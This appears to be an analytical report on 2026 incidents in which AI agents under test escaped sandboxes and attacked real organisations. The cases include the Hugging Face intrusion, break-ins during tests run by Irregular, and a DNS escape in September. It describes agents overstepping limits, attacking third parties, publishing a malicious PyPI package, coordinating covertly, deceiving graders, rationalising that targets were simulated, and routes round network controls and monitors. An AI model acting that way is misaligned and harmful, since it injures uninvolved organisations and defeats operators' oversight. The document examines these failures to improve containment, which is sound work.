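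OpenAI's own alarm came at 12:03 on 19 July and had no apparent connection with Hugging Face. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's cloud systems from inside the test environment. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alarm. OpenAI writes that it stopped the tests "shortly after" investigating the alert. Five and a half hours may be a quick response to a human intruder, but in that time these agents took control of one of the underlying machines and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

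On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two because its attacker had stolen them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that the two incidents were probably the same and published the news on 21 July.

Perrigo (2026) writes in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI employees did not direct or oversee the break-in and were unaware of it for several days. That is fair for the break-in itself, but some employees had known for weeks that agents were getting out of their containers. The table counts the days from the first command on a Hugging Face server.

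| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI's staff apparently knew | Days from the first command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file of its own to Artifactory | Nothing | 82 before |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory | One team saw the message board and disallowed internet access | 46 before |
| 27 June | Alert about network scanning | Responders knew of the message board and let the run continue | 14 before |
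| 5 July | Investigation of the outage | Agents had administrator-level control of Artifactory | 6 before |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume | Leaders did not know about the message board | 4 before |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server | Nothing | 3 before |
| 11 July | First command on a Hugging Face server | Nothing | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | An unidentified AI system had attacked Hugging Face | 5 after |
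| 19 July | Alert about OpenAI's cloud systems; tests stop | Agents were attacking OpenAI itself | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare credentials | The two incidents were probably the same | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes | | 10 after |

### The tasks that no model had solved

Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) went unsolved by every model in OpenAI's internal tests and may be impossible. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

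OpenAI had also let some agents reason far more than its products allow, to measure their maximum ability. The models rarely gave up. The longer they worked, the more often they turned to methods outside the rules, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. An agent that could not find a legitimate solution had no approved way to stop and say so. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the report, uses the heading "Difficult tasks without a safe exit" for this problem.

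The 93% figure is limited as evidence because it counts the tasks that agents discussed, not the tasks that led to break-ins. It also can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time, since an agent stuck on a hard task runs for longer and has more time to come across the board. And a task that no model has solved may be very hard rather than impossible, though this distinction hardly matters for containment because the agent behaves the same way in both cases.

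Testers have a reason to keep the 198 tasks, though removing them would have been easy: a stronger model could show its strength by solving tasks that no current model can. A time limit, or credit for honestly reporting failure, would have weakened the test less than removing the tasks. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

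### How the environment compared with its description

In the introduction to its August report, OpenAI says it runs these tests in an isolated environment, separate from its internal infrastructure and the public internet. This description is only partly accurate, and so is the heading, which calls the environment secure.

The test environment blocked direct connections to the internet, as the refused attempt on 9 July showed, but it did not prevent indirect ones. Its separation from internal infrastructure was weaker. The containers could reach an internal server that many other jobs used, and from there agents eventually reached OpenAI's store of secrets. The runs also shared a login and a place to leave files, so from at least mid-May one run could affect another.

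Monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI's security tools watched the machines and raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research jobs such as these. Mowshowitz's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* quotes a stronger claim by the journalist Harry Booth, that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. Reading the models' reasoning might have helped a good deal, since OpenAI found afterwards that the models had written quite openly about trying to deceive the automated graders.

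It is harder to show that OpenAI broke its earlier promises. Its Frontier Governance Framework describes sandboxed models with outgoing traffic restricted "by default", and that was arguably true throughout. On-call staff responded to the alert of 27 June, as the Preparedness Framework requires for High models. That framework also requires segmented networks, where OpenAI's record looks worse, given how far the agents moved on 19 July. Still, OpenAI could have met most of these commitments as written and had the same incident.

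In the opening section's terms, most of this was a design that worked as intended but was too weak for the models inside it. OpenAI chose the shared server and the shared login. There were also mistakes in carrying out the design. In the Black Hat talk, as Willison quotes it, OpenAI acknowledged that some service accounts (accounts that programs use) were misconfigured and had more permissions than they needed. On 19 July, the agents also exploited a publicly known flaw in the operating system, and a different model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in a part of the server readable by anyone on the network.

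### OpenAI's defence and the reply

OpenAI argues that the environment had several layers of protection and that an unusual combination of events defeated them: unknown flaws in supporting software, indirect routes through the network, and agents that cooperated without being asked. It calls the incident the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking others without authorisation. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the company described it as a warning shot. OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the earlier signs could have led it to respond sooner.

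Security specialists have mostly replied that the sandbox was badly built. The security engineer Marius Horatau argues this most fully in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), where he calls a networked component that every agent could reach "just bad design" and a classic failure of isolation. He writes that his field has dealt with the problem for more than 30 years, and that designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume an attacker will eventually break out, so they limit the damage in advance. Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos told IT Brew, in *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, that a test like this should run on machines with no internet connection. In the same article, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University called OpenAI's evaluations "maybe a little sloppy". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous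 Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise concludes that the main lessons are old ones, starting with the need to isolate whatever executes code.

The defence that the flaws were unknown is partly valid, because no company can patch a weakness that nobody has reported, and agents found several in Artifactory within weeks. But a company that tests whether models can discover such flaws has to expect them to succeed sometimes, so its sandbox should still contain them when one component fails. The defence also does not cover the message board, which required no flaw, or the publicly known flaw that agents exploited on 19 July.

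New capabilities are a better excuse for the events of May than for those of July. Cooperation between separate runs was probably hard to foresee in the spring. But responders had seen it by 27 June, and by 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of the one server that connected their containers to the outside. On 8 July agents used a flaw that was new to OpenAI, but they took a route it already knew about.

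OpenAI can be excused for missing the file of 20 April, and perhaps the notes of mid-May, because their significance is clearer in hindsight. The later decisions are harder to excuse because people had the relevant facts at the time. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs, which is a fair reading of OpenAI's own chronology. But the critics underrate how difficult it would have been to separate the agents completely from the internet. Agents in many of these jobs needed to install software, so OpenAI would have had to stock every package in advance. That would have been slower but feasible, as OpenAI removed Artifactory from the platform altogether after the incident.

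### An untested claim about current monitoring

OpenAI says in the report that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running in July, the system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

This is plausible, since the models wrote openly about much of what they were doing, but OpenAI's report gives no test results for it. The closest evidence concerns a different tool, the "auto-review" system that checks risky actions in OpenAI's coding product. In preliminary experiments, that system flagged most of the dangerous actions in each incident transcript OpenAI tried. OpenAI also says that hindsight has improved its ability to find this type of behaviour. But a detector adjusted after an incident will tend to do well on that incident and may do worse on the next one. OpenAI also does not give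 the rate of false alarms, which matters because responders who get many false alerts about hacking tests will learn to dismiss them.

Even if the claim is correct, an extra day's warning helps only if someone then stops the test. OpenAI's existing tools raised an alarm 14 days before the breach, and the run continued. The company's new 30-minute rule for pausing a suspicious run would probably have made more difference on 27 June than a better detector, because the responders had already confirmed the alert was real.

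## Anthropic, Meta and Google: tests run with the contractor Irregular

Some of Anthropic's models had internet access from the start, whereas OpenAI's had to exploit a package server to get it. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines, supplied by the contractor Irregular, had a live connection. From April 2026 onwards, Claude models used that connection to break into the systems of three organisations. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also broke into real systems during tests with Irregular.

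### How the false statement reached the model

Anthropic told a model, not the public, that it had "no internet access", but this was still a factual claim. Anthropic blames the error on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and, elsewhere in the same post, on a misconfiguration. A misunderstanding could mean that Irregular opened the network on purpose because it thought Anthropic wanted that, whereas a misconfiguration means that both companies wanted a closed network and somebody set it up wrongly. Misconfiguration fits better, because Anthropic says neither company knew about the open connection. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a similar account at a conference in November. According to Mint's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he said an error had left the "isolation guards" set up differently from the plan for these tests.

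This kind of setting is easy to get wrong because Irregular varies the network and other parameters between experiments, and it considers internet access necessary for some of them. Someone therefore had to check for each test whether the connection was closed. Neither company has said who was responsible for this.

The statement probably began as Irregular's plan for a closed network. Whoever wrote Anthropic's prompt seems to have treated the plan as a description of the actual machines, and Claude then took that description as fact. Probably nobody had tried to open a web page from the machine Claude was using. Both companies had an excuse for not trying, since Anthropic could assume that Irregular had tested the environment it built, and Irregular could assume that Anthropic would check anything it put in a prompt.

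OpenAI disclosed on 4 August that its models had received the same false assurance in tests with Irregular, but it did not say who had written the models' instructions. The assurance probably came from Irregular's description of the environment, which none of the companies has published, because the same mistake is unlikely to have arisen twice independently. Irregular's list of lessons supports this reading, as the firm now plans a clearer process for documenting the setup of each exercise and agreeing on it with the client.

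*AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in the security trade publication SC Media, attributes the gap to how companies buy tests. A contract with human testers normally lists the targets, excluded systems, credentials and stop conditions, and these terms all assume that the environment behaves as both parties think it does. The commentary recommends that every test leave a "receipt", like the record engineers keep of which version of a system ran, with what configuration and on whose approval. A receipt would help a client find out afterwards whether its runs passed through a faulty setup. It would prevent an incident only if somebody checked the actual configuration, because a receipt copied from the design documents would have repeated the error.

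### The review of 141,006 runs

Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. On 23 July it began reading old transcripts, found runs that might have reached the internet, and stopped all its hacking tests. By 24 July it had identified all three incidents.

The review covered 141,006 runs in which, by Anthropic's account, Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic does not say how many had an open connection or how many used Irregular's machines. The review found break-ins in six runs. Four of these hit the same organisation, and the other two hit one organisation each.

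Anthropic's staff thus needed about two days to find break-ins that had gone unnoticed since April. The evidence had been in the transcripts all along, and searching them was evidently feasible. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins, so Anthropic could not have relied on the victims to report them. Anthropic declined to name any of the three affected organisations, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

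The speed of the search is also a reason to treat the count as provisional. Nobody can read 141,006 transcripts in two days, so the search must have depended heavily on software, and Anthropic does not describe how the search worked or how often it might miss an incident. The company has since disclosed a fourth incident, which the next section covers.

### What the three models did

A different model caused each incident, and each incident happened in a different fictional scenario. All three models had their normal safety training but ran with the customer safeguards off.

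In one scenario, Irregular had given its fictional company a name that matched the web address of a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data, which Anthropic considers the most serious effect of the three incidents. The model's written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the company as real in all four runs, but it carried on each time. In two of the runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

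Claude Mythos 5 reached its victims through PyPI, the public registry of Python software packages. A document in its scenario told employees of a made-up company to install a package that did not exist, so Claude set out to publish a malicious one under that name. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, and getting an address seemed to require a phone number. Claude tried several ways to get money to pay for a number, but all of them failed. It then found a free email provider that worked and uploaded the package.

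PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude's code copied the company's credentials, which Claude used to get further into its infrastructure. The company had no connection with the exercise, and Claude had no prior information that the company existed.

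Early in that run, Claude had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated, because it did not recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that verify the identity of websites, and because the machine's calendar showed the year 2026. The authorities were genuine and the year was correct. When automated scanners began installing the package, Claude assumed they were scripted characters in the exercise.

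The third model, an internal research version, could not reach its fictional target either, so it scanned about 9,000 targets online and broke into one company's web application using well-known techniques. Later it found that the machine it had entered was in a cloud account unrelated to the challenge. It inferred that the target was real and stopped without anyone telling it to.

### The checks that Anthropic and Irregular did not make

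Anthropic says the two companies could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely by testing every route to the internet before the runs and monitoring the logs during them. It says both could also have reviewed transcripts or network records more thoroughly afterwards.

The first of these would have taken the least effort and been the most effective. An attempt to contact an outside address from the test machine would have succeeded, and that alone would have shown that the prompt was false before any model did anything.

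Irregular's instructions gave the model the internal addresses of its target, so the firm knew which destinations were legitimate. Software that compared each connection with those addresses would almost certainly have detected a scan of 9,000 outside targets. Irregular stresses that hacking tests are generally hard to monitor, but that is a weak defence here.

Anthropic also thinks Claude would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. This is plausible, but Anthropic reports no test of it, and one comparable case suggests the effect may be limited. The prompt in AISI's July test specified which systems were in scope, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still registered accounts with outside services and reused a login token that another developer's agent had left in public view. AISI's prompt had no explicit rule about using the internet, and a prompt with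 one might have worked better.

### Operational failure or alignment failure

Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An operational failure is a mistake by the people running the tests, while an alignment failure is when the model pursues something its developer did not intend.

There is a good case for Anthropic's view. None of the incidents could have happened in this way on a closed network. The task was to attack, the prompt contained a false statement, and test environments often include realistic details, so a company that looked real was not clear evidence that anything had gone wrong. Anthropic found no run in which a model pursued a goal of its own. A human tester with the same briefing might also have attacked the wrong company at first.

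Anthropic writes that when a model recognised a system as real and kept going, it did so because it assumed this was part of the challenge. The case for this explanation is weakest for Opus 4.7. Anthropic's own description of the incident supports it for only two of the four runs and doesn't explain the other two.

Mythos 5 is harder to classify. The false prompt gave it reason to assume at first that everything was simulated. But it had worked out what would be wrong with publishing the package, and then accepted very poor evidence for the one conclusion that let it continue. Anthropic concedes that the model's conduct was less than ideal whatever it believed about its surroundings, and plans more training in this area, which would be unnecessary if the only fault had been in the network.

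Anthropic is right to prioritise repairing the network over the model. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all three incidents, while better judgment by the models would have prevented the PyPI attack and cut short the other two. But the label gives little indication of how the same models would behave outside a test, where agents often have internet access because their work requires it. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, but its post includes no test of this.

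In October 2026, the US standards and security agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody directed it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be implicit, and they include those that define the scope of the task. Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether the model meant well or whether someone had misconfigured the network.

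The PyPI attack fits the definition fairly well. Nobody had directed Claude to publish malware, and Anthropic plainly meant the exercise to stay inside the simulation. Anthropic had asked Claude to capture the flag without limiting where it could look, but the word "implicit" seems to cover that situation. Showing that an incident was an operational failure therefore doesn't rule out that it was also a control incident.

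Anthropic finds it somewhat encouraging that its newest model was the one that stopped, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The warning deserves more weight, because the models worked on different scenarios and found different evidence that their targets were real, and the newest model had already broken into a company before it stopped.

### OpenAI's separate incident with Irregular

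The Record, a news site owned by the security firm Recorded Future, counts OpenAI among the clients whose models broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. This incident is separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, as OpenAI says in its post of 4 August and Martin (2026) says in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

The two cases also have different causes, because in Irregular's test the connection was already open. The fictional target again shared its name with a real web address, and an OpenAI model, which OpenAI does not name, exploited a basic weakness in the real website. The model also found and used credentials for operating the site. OpenAI learned of the incident from Irregular on 29 July. At the time of the post, Irregular had found no effect beyond the website's own data, but its audit was still running.

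### Meta's disclosure in August

Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August, after a press report. Gold, reporting for CNN, quotes a spokesperson as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet during evaluation". *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Star, reports that Meta also said the model had exploited a security weakness in a third-party service, much as in the cases at other companies.

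In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann reports a more serious claim from a person familiar with the matter, who said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had changed the victim's internal systems. The claim rests on this one unnamed source, and Meta's quoted statements neither confirm nor deny it. The other companies described models that mostly read or copied data, whereas unauthorised changes can be harder for a victim to find and undo. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would issue a full retrospective.

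### Google's confirmation in September

The Google incidents took place in May, but Google confirmed them only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*, Google's Gemini model was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, but it guessed a password and got into the real company's service. It also searched the web for the company's name and found public repositories containing other companies' credentials. It used these to enter more systems, bringing the number of affected companies to three.

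Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Gemini believed the websites were within the scope of the test. Telecom Talk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that Gemini stopped in all three cases, apparently after recognising that the organisations were real. Google said Gemini had caused no harm, and Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that it reportedly retrieved no information. If so, these were the mildest of the known break-ins. All these details come from Google or press reports, and nobody has named the three companies, so outsiders cannot ask them what happened.

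Google reportedly did not regard the behaviour as misalignment, because the model had stopped. Requiring the model to stop is a stricter test than Anthropic's, and Opus 4.7 would fail it.

Google gave a weaker reason for not having announced the incidents. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that the company said it had no need to, because its safety checks had worked as intended. It is hard to see which checks it meant, since the network was open when it should have been closed and Gemini had logged in to three companies' systems before it stopped. The model's own behaviour limited the damage. Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July. If Google first learned of the break-ins then, no human or automated check had caught them for about two months.

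The article also says that Claude, unlike Gemini, did not stop when it realised that its targets were real. That is true of Opus 4.7, but Anthropic's research model did stop, as the table shows.

| Developer and model | What the model entered | Reported effect | Did it stop once it had evidence that the target was real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the fictional target's name | Took credentials; reached several hundred rows of production data | No, in any of four runs |
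| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran its package, one of them a security company's | Took credentials and used them to go further | No; it decided the internet was simulated |
| Anthropic, research model | One company, found by scanning about 9,000 targets | Compromised a web application | Yes, after breaking in |
| OpenAI, model not named | A website with the fictional target's name | Found and used the site's credentials | OpenAI does not say |
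| Meta, Muse Spark | A third-party service | Changed internal systems, according to one unnamed source | Meta does not say |
| Google, Gemini | Three companies, one with the fictional target's name | No harm, according to Google | Yes, after logging in |

### Irregular's account

Irregular began in 2023 as Pattern Labs and has about 50 employees, according to *המודלים השתוללו ואלופי הדיבייט מת"א תפסו כותרות ראשיות בעולם*, a Hebrew profile in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. In its first public comment, quoted in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), the firm called in general terms for closer cooperation across the industry. After Meta's disclosure, an Irregular spokesperson called the cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue".

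Martin then asked whether the publicly known companies were the only clients affected. On 7 August he reported that Irregular had declined to answer, saying its investigation was continuing and it could not "go into further details". Six weeks later, after Google had come forward, Irregular said it had informed all the affected developers in late July. So when it declined to answer Martin, it already knew the public list was incomplete. It may have owed Google confidentiality, which would be a good reason not to answer, but it did not give that reason.

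Irregular's longer account, published later in August, has a similar problem. Its summary says that Irregular timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had made none. A later passage is more accurate, saying only that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. Perhaps Irregular did not count a client that had chosen to say nothing, but a reader of the summary would still have concluded that only the companies that had commented were involved.

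The same summary traces the issue to a single test scenario and says that the disclosures are "not materially separate incidents". This conflicts with Anthropic's account, in which three different fictional scenarios led to three incidents. The name that matched a real company explains the cases at OpenAI and Google and the one with Opus 4.7. It does not explain the PyPI package or the scan of 9,000 targets, which shared only the open connection with those cases. If the cases share a cause, it was a network setting that affected at least three scenarios, and withdrawing one scenario would not have fixed it.

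Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticised the post in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He pointed out that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one, and that Irregular gave no total. He also found that Irregular had given three explanations for the name match. It first blamed human oversight, then wrote that the real address was not widely known, and later said that new addresses can appear after the designers have chosen a name. Woodward argued that only one of these can be the actual cause.

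The first two are compatible, since a careless check could easily miss an obscure website. The third doesn't seem to apply, because Irregular wrote that its initial review had failed to identify the connection, which implies the address already existed. Obscurity is also a poor excuse, because anyone can look up whether a web address is registered, however few people visit it.

Some of the criticism of Irregular's post is overstated. In the current version, Irregular says it made sure the affected third parties were notified, although The Record writes that Irregular didn't say whether it had notified them. Irregular also disclosed that models from several clients had attacked the same real address, although The Record found nothing new in the post. Woodward's broader complaint is stronger. Irregular gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the repairs and offered no way to verify them,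 so an outside reader can't disprove anything in the post. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec said that monitoring such tests is essentially Irregular's job.

Irregular has added little since. In August, Lahav published an essay of about 11,000 words on the future of AI security that left out the specifics of the failure. In September the firm said it had resolved all known issues weeks earlier. At the November conference, Lahav attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure and, Mint reports, said that the problem "was solved during the same day where everything happened". He must have meant the day the firm discovered it, since the break-ins had begun in April. He also said the fault lay in the isolation settings, which makes the cause clearer than the August post did. He did not explain who chose those settings, why nobody tested them or how many tests ran with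 them. Irregular also promised a white paper on safer testing but gave no date.

### Why one error affected four companies' claims

In a hypothetical example, four developers each say that their hacking tests run on closed networks, and each statement has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong. If each company builds and checks its own network, the chance that all four statements are wrong is 1 in 100 million. If all four companies rely on one contractor's settings and none checks them, the chance is still 1 in 100. The four statements then provide no more evidence than one, but a reader who sees them in separate publications has no way of knowing this.

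This kind of dependence was likely because much of the industry used Irregular. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had cited the firm's tests in the system cards for several models, including o3 and GPT-5, and that Anthropic and the UK government both used its scoring framework. Irregular advertised its work for several leading developers as a sign of quality. For customers and regulators, that work also meant that a fault at Irregular could make several companies' descriptions of their tests false at once.

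The shared supplier also makes the victims hard to count. The four developers' disclosures add up to eight organisations, excluding the other systems that ran the PyPI package. But Irregular confirmed that different clients' models had attacked the same real address, so one small business probably appears in the accounts of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and perhaps in Meta's. Competing companies' models broke into that business because one engineering team had picked its name for an exercise. Counting it only once could reduce the total to as few as five.

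It is less clear that any company broke a written promise. OpenAI committed to vetting its suppliers, but only for models rated High, and it has not said which model was involved. It is also doubtful that the commitment covers evaluation contractors. If the commitment does apply here, the vetting missed a connection that a simple test would have revealed. The failures probably changed the test results very little, since so few of Irregular's simulations went wrong, but they weakened the assurance that the models were contained during the tests.

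Sharing a supplier had one advantage, which was that Anthropic's search led to the discovery of break-ins by four companies' models, including some by Gemini that might otherwise have stayed unknown. After Anthropic found the open connection, it told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. The warning could have come sooner. Anthropic had stopped its own tests on 23 July, and in the four days before it told Irregular, another client could have gone on testing through the same connection. None of the companies has reported that this happened.

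Developers who wanted to drop Irregular over the incidents would have had few alternatives. Globes, citing the broadcaster CNBC, describes it as one of a handful of organisations in the world able to run advanced tests of this type. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would keep working with it. Globes also reports that Irregular received more enquiries from potential clients and more job applications after the incidents became public.

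## What happened after the companies promised repairs

By the end of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a long account of what they were changing. These repair plans were new claims about security practice that could be checked against later events. The first serious check on OpenAI's plan came after 25 days, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI believed was offline.

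An incident that happened before a repair is not evidence that the repair failed, even if the incident became public afterwards. In September, for example, the public learned that an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates that incident to June, so it does not show whether the controls OpenAI introduced in August work.

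### What OpenAI had finished by 26 August

OpenAI ended its August report with an action plan. It listed many of the measures under "Changes made", although a good number were unfinished. The plan gives no completion dates, so readers can judge each item's progress only from its wording.

OpenAI said its rules for high-risk or untrusted model code were already in force. This code had to run in virtual machines, and technical controls blocked it from the internet, directly or indirectly, except for a service that supplied cached web content. Two separate layers of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster, limited what it could contact. OpenAI had also extended chain-of-thought monitoring to tests of its most advanced models and to their reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

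OpenAI was still limiting outgoing connections across its research clusters and restricting or replacing shared services that could offer a way round the barriers. It was also developing software to halt all tests of a given type at once, and a mechanism to end a test if on-call staff did not answer a page.

The plan for making decisions was the least advanced. OpenAI wrote that a future protocol would define which behaviour staff must escalate, who responds, and who may pause or restart the activity. This was arguably the most important repair, because on 27 June responders had understood what the agents were doing and still let the run continue.

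### The 30-minute rule

In August, OpenAI had one rule about stopping ready. It expects teams it pages to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes stopping the default, whereas the run in June continued because nobody decided that it had to stop.

The rule starts with a page, but OpenAI promises a page at any hour only for the most severe alerts, such as the violation of a critical security boundary. Other alerts produce an ordinary notification, for which OpenAI set a separate target of 30 minutes. If a severe alert took that long to reach someone, and that person then used the full half hour, an agent could continue for an hour after the software detected it. That is a long time for an agent working at machine speed, though much shorter than the five and a half hours that passed on 19 July.

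The rule also depends on people acting. OpenAI "expects" a pause and gives responders the option to end an experiment, but a person who hesitates can still leave it running. The unfinished shutdown mechanism would have covered cases where nobody answers, but not necessarily those where somebody answers and then does nothing.

### The escape of 20 September

CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* reports that the 20 September run was reinforcement learning, not a hacking test. The agent was meant to search a stored copy of the web to identify a blog post's author from biographical clues. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's account of what followed.

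The search tool returned unrelated results, so the agent tried other search engines, but those requests failed. It then guessed that its task came from BrowseComp, a public benchmark of hard-to-find information, and looked for the answer in a copy of the dataset it found in the stored web pages. Next, it began testing the network. The environment blocked a direct request to a public chatbot, but the Domain Name System (DNS), the service that looks up web addresses, could still reach the outside world, and the agent used it to send the chatbot questions. After receiving an answer to a test question about the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and four asked how it could search the web, fetch pages or get a wider connection.

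No account of the incident describes damage to anyone else's systems. But the last four questions show the agent was trying to get more access, so it mattered how quickly somebody stopped it.

TechSpot reports that the monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which OpenAI says led to confusion about whether anyone should have stopped it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. If the 30-minute limit began when that person acknowledged the alert, the stop came about two hours late.

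These times come from OpenAI, so they do not depend on the lawsuit California filed on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) covered the filing.

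### Whether the rule applied

There is a good case that the rule should have applied. The August plan had extended monitoring to this kind of training. An agent that reaches the live internet from an offline environment also seems to fit OpenAI's example of a severe alert, violating a critical security boundary.

The rule applies only if the reviewer was "paged", which is unclear. Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that the reviewer acknowledged the alert on Slack, but the alert may have been a page or an ordinary notification. If it was a page, staff did not follow the rule, because the alarm was real and nobody could have shown that it was false. If it was a notification, the rule did not apply as written, but OpenAI's system had ranked an escape to the internet below its most severe alerts. That would also be a fault in the repair, and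 possibly a worse one, since it would affect every similar escape.

The automatic stop also failed in its first publicly known use. OpenAI was right to want one, but staff who expect software to end a run may be slower to end it themselves. The confusion OpenAI describes looks like an example. A sensible rule would require whoever acknowledges an alert to check that the run has stopped.

Some of the August repairs worked. In May, agents used a message board for about two weeks before any team is known to have noticed, whereas in September the software detected the behaviour in 15 minutes. The delay in September came after detection, as it had in June.

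### What the escape showed about the network repairs

OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough to carry out. OpenAI says it assumed in the safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. It says it also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, and this second assumption held.

The first is harder to reconcile with the August plan, in which OpenAI described two layers of network isolation as already in place. After the escape, OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers and said that either one would have prevented the access, so neither layer covered this route on 20 September.

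OpenAI might answer that the August claim applied only to high-risk or untrusted code, and that a task about a blog post involved neither. The claim could then be literally true, but OpenAI would be judging a run's risk by the subject of the task. That is a poor guide, because the danger depends on what the model can do when it gets stuck. The agents' first known attempt to break out through the package server, in May, came during a spreadsheet task.

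The model had also received a penalty for this kind of behaviour during training, but it still found and used the route. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and, according to TechSpot, planned a new run with further alignment improvements. The August plan had promised thresholds for intervening when a model misbehaves in training, and abandoning a model is a costly and fairly convincing example of such an intervention.

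### The pause and its end

On 25 September OpenAI said it had stopped the affected run and would pause all other training, testing and tool-based use of its most capable models. It said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

OpenAI's September pause was its second in two months. The first lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI intended to release, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The September pause covered more kinds of work and had no fixed length.

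OpenAI ended its pause in training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on the September announcement could have believed the pause was still in force.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying the pause lasted 11 days. Eleven days before 1 October was 20 September, the day of the escape. But OpenAI had written that it stopped the affected run first and "subsequently" decided on the wider pause. The wider pause therefore lasted between 6 and 11 days, depending on when OpenAI decided on it.

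Both conditions concerned work that only OpenAI could see, so the evidence that it met them is its own account. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, had asked in Doan's article whether the company would apply a quick patch or look for the root cause. The October account describes much more than a patch to one service.

### OpenAI's test of its own containment

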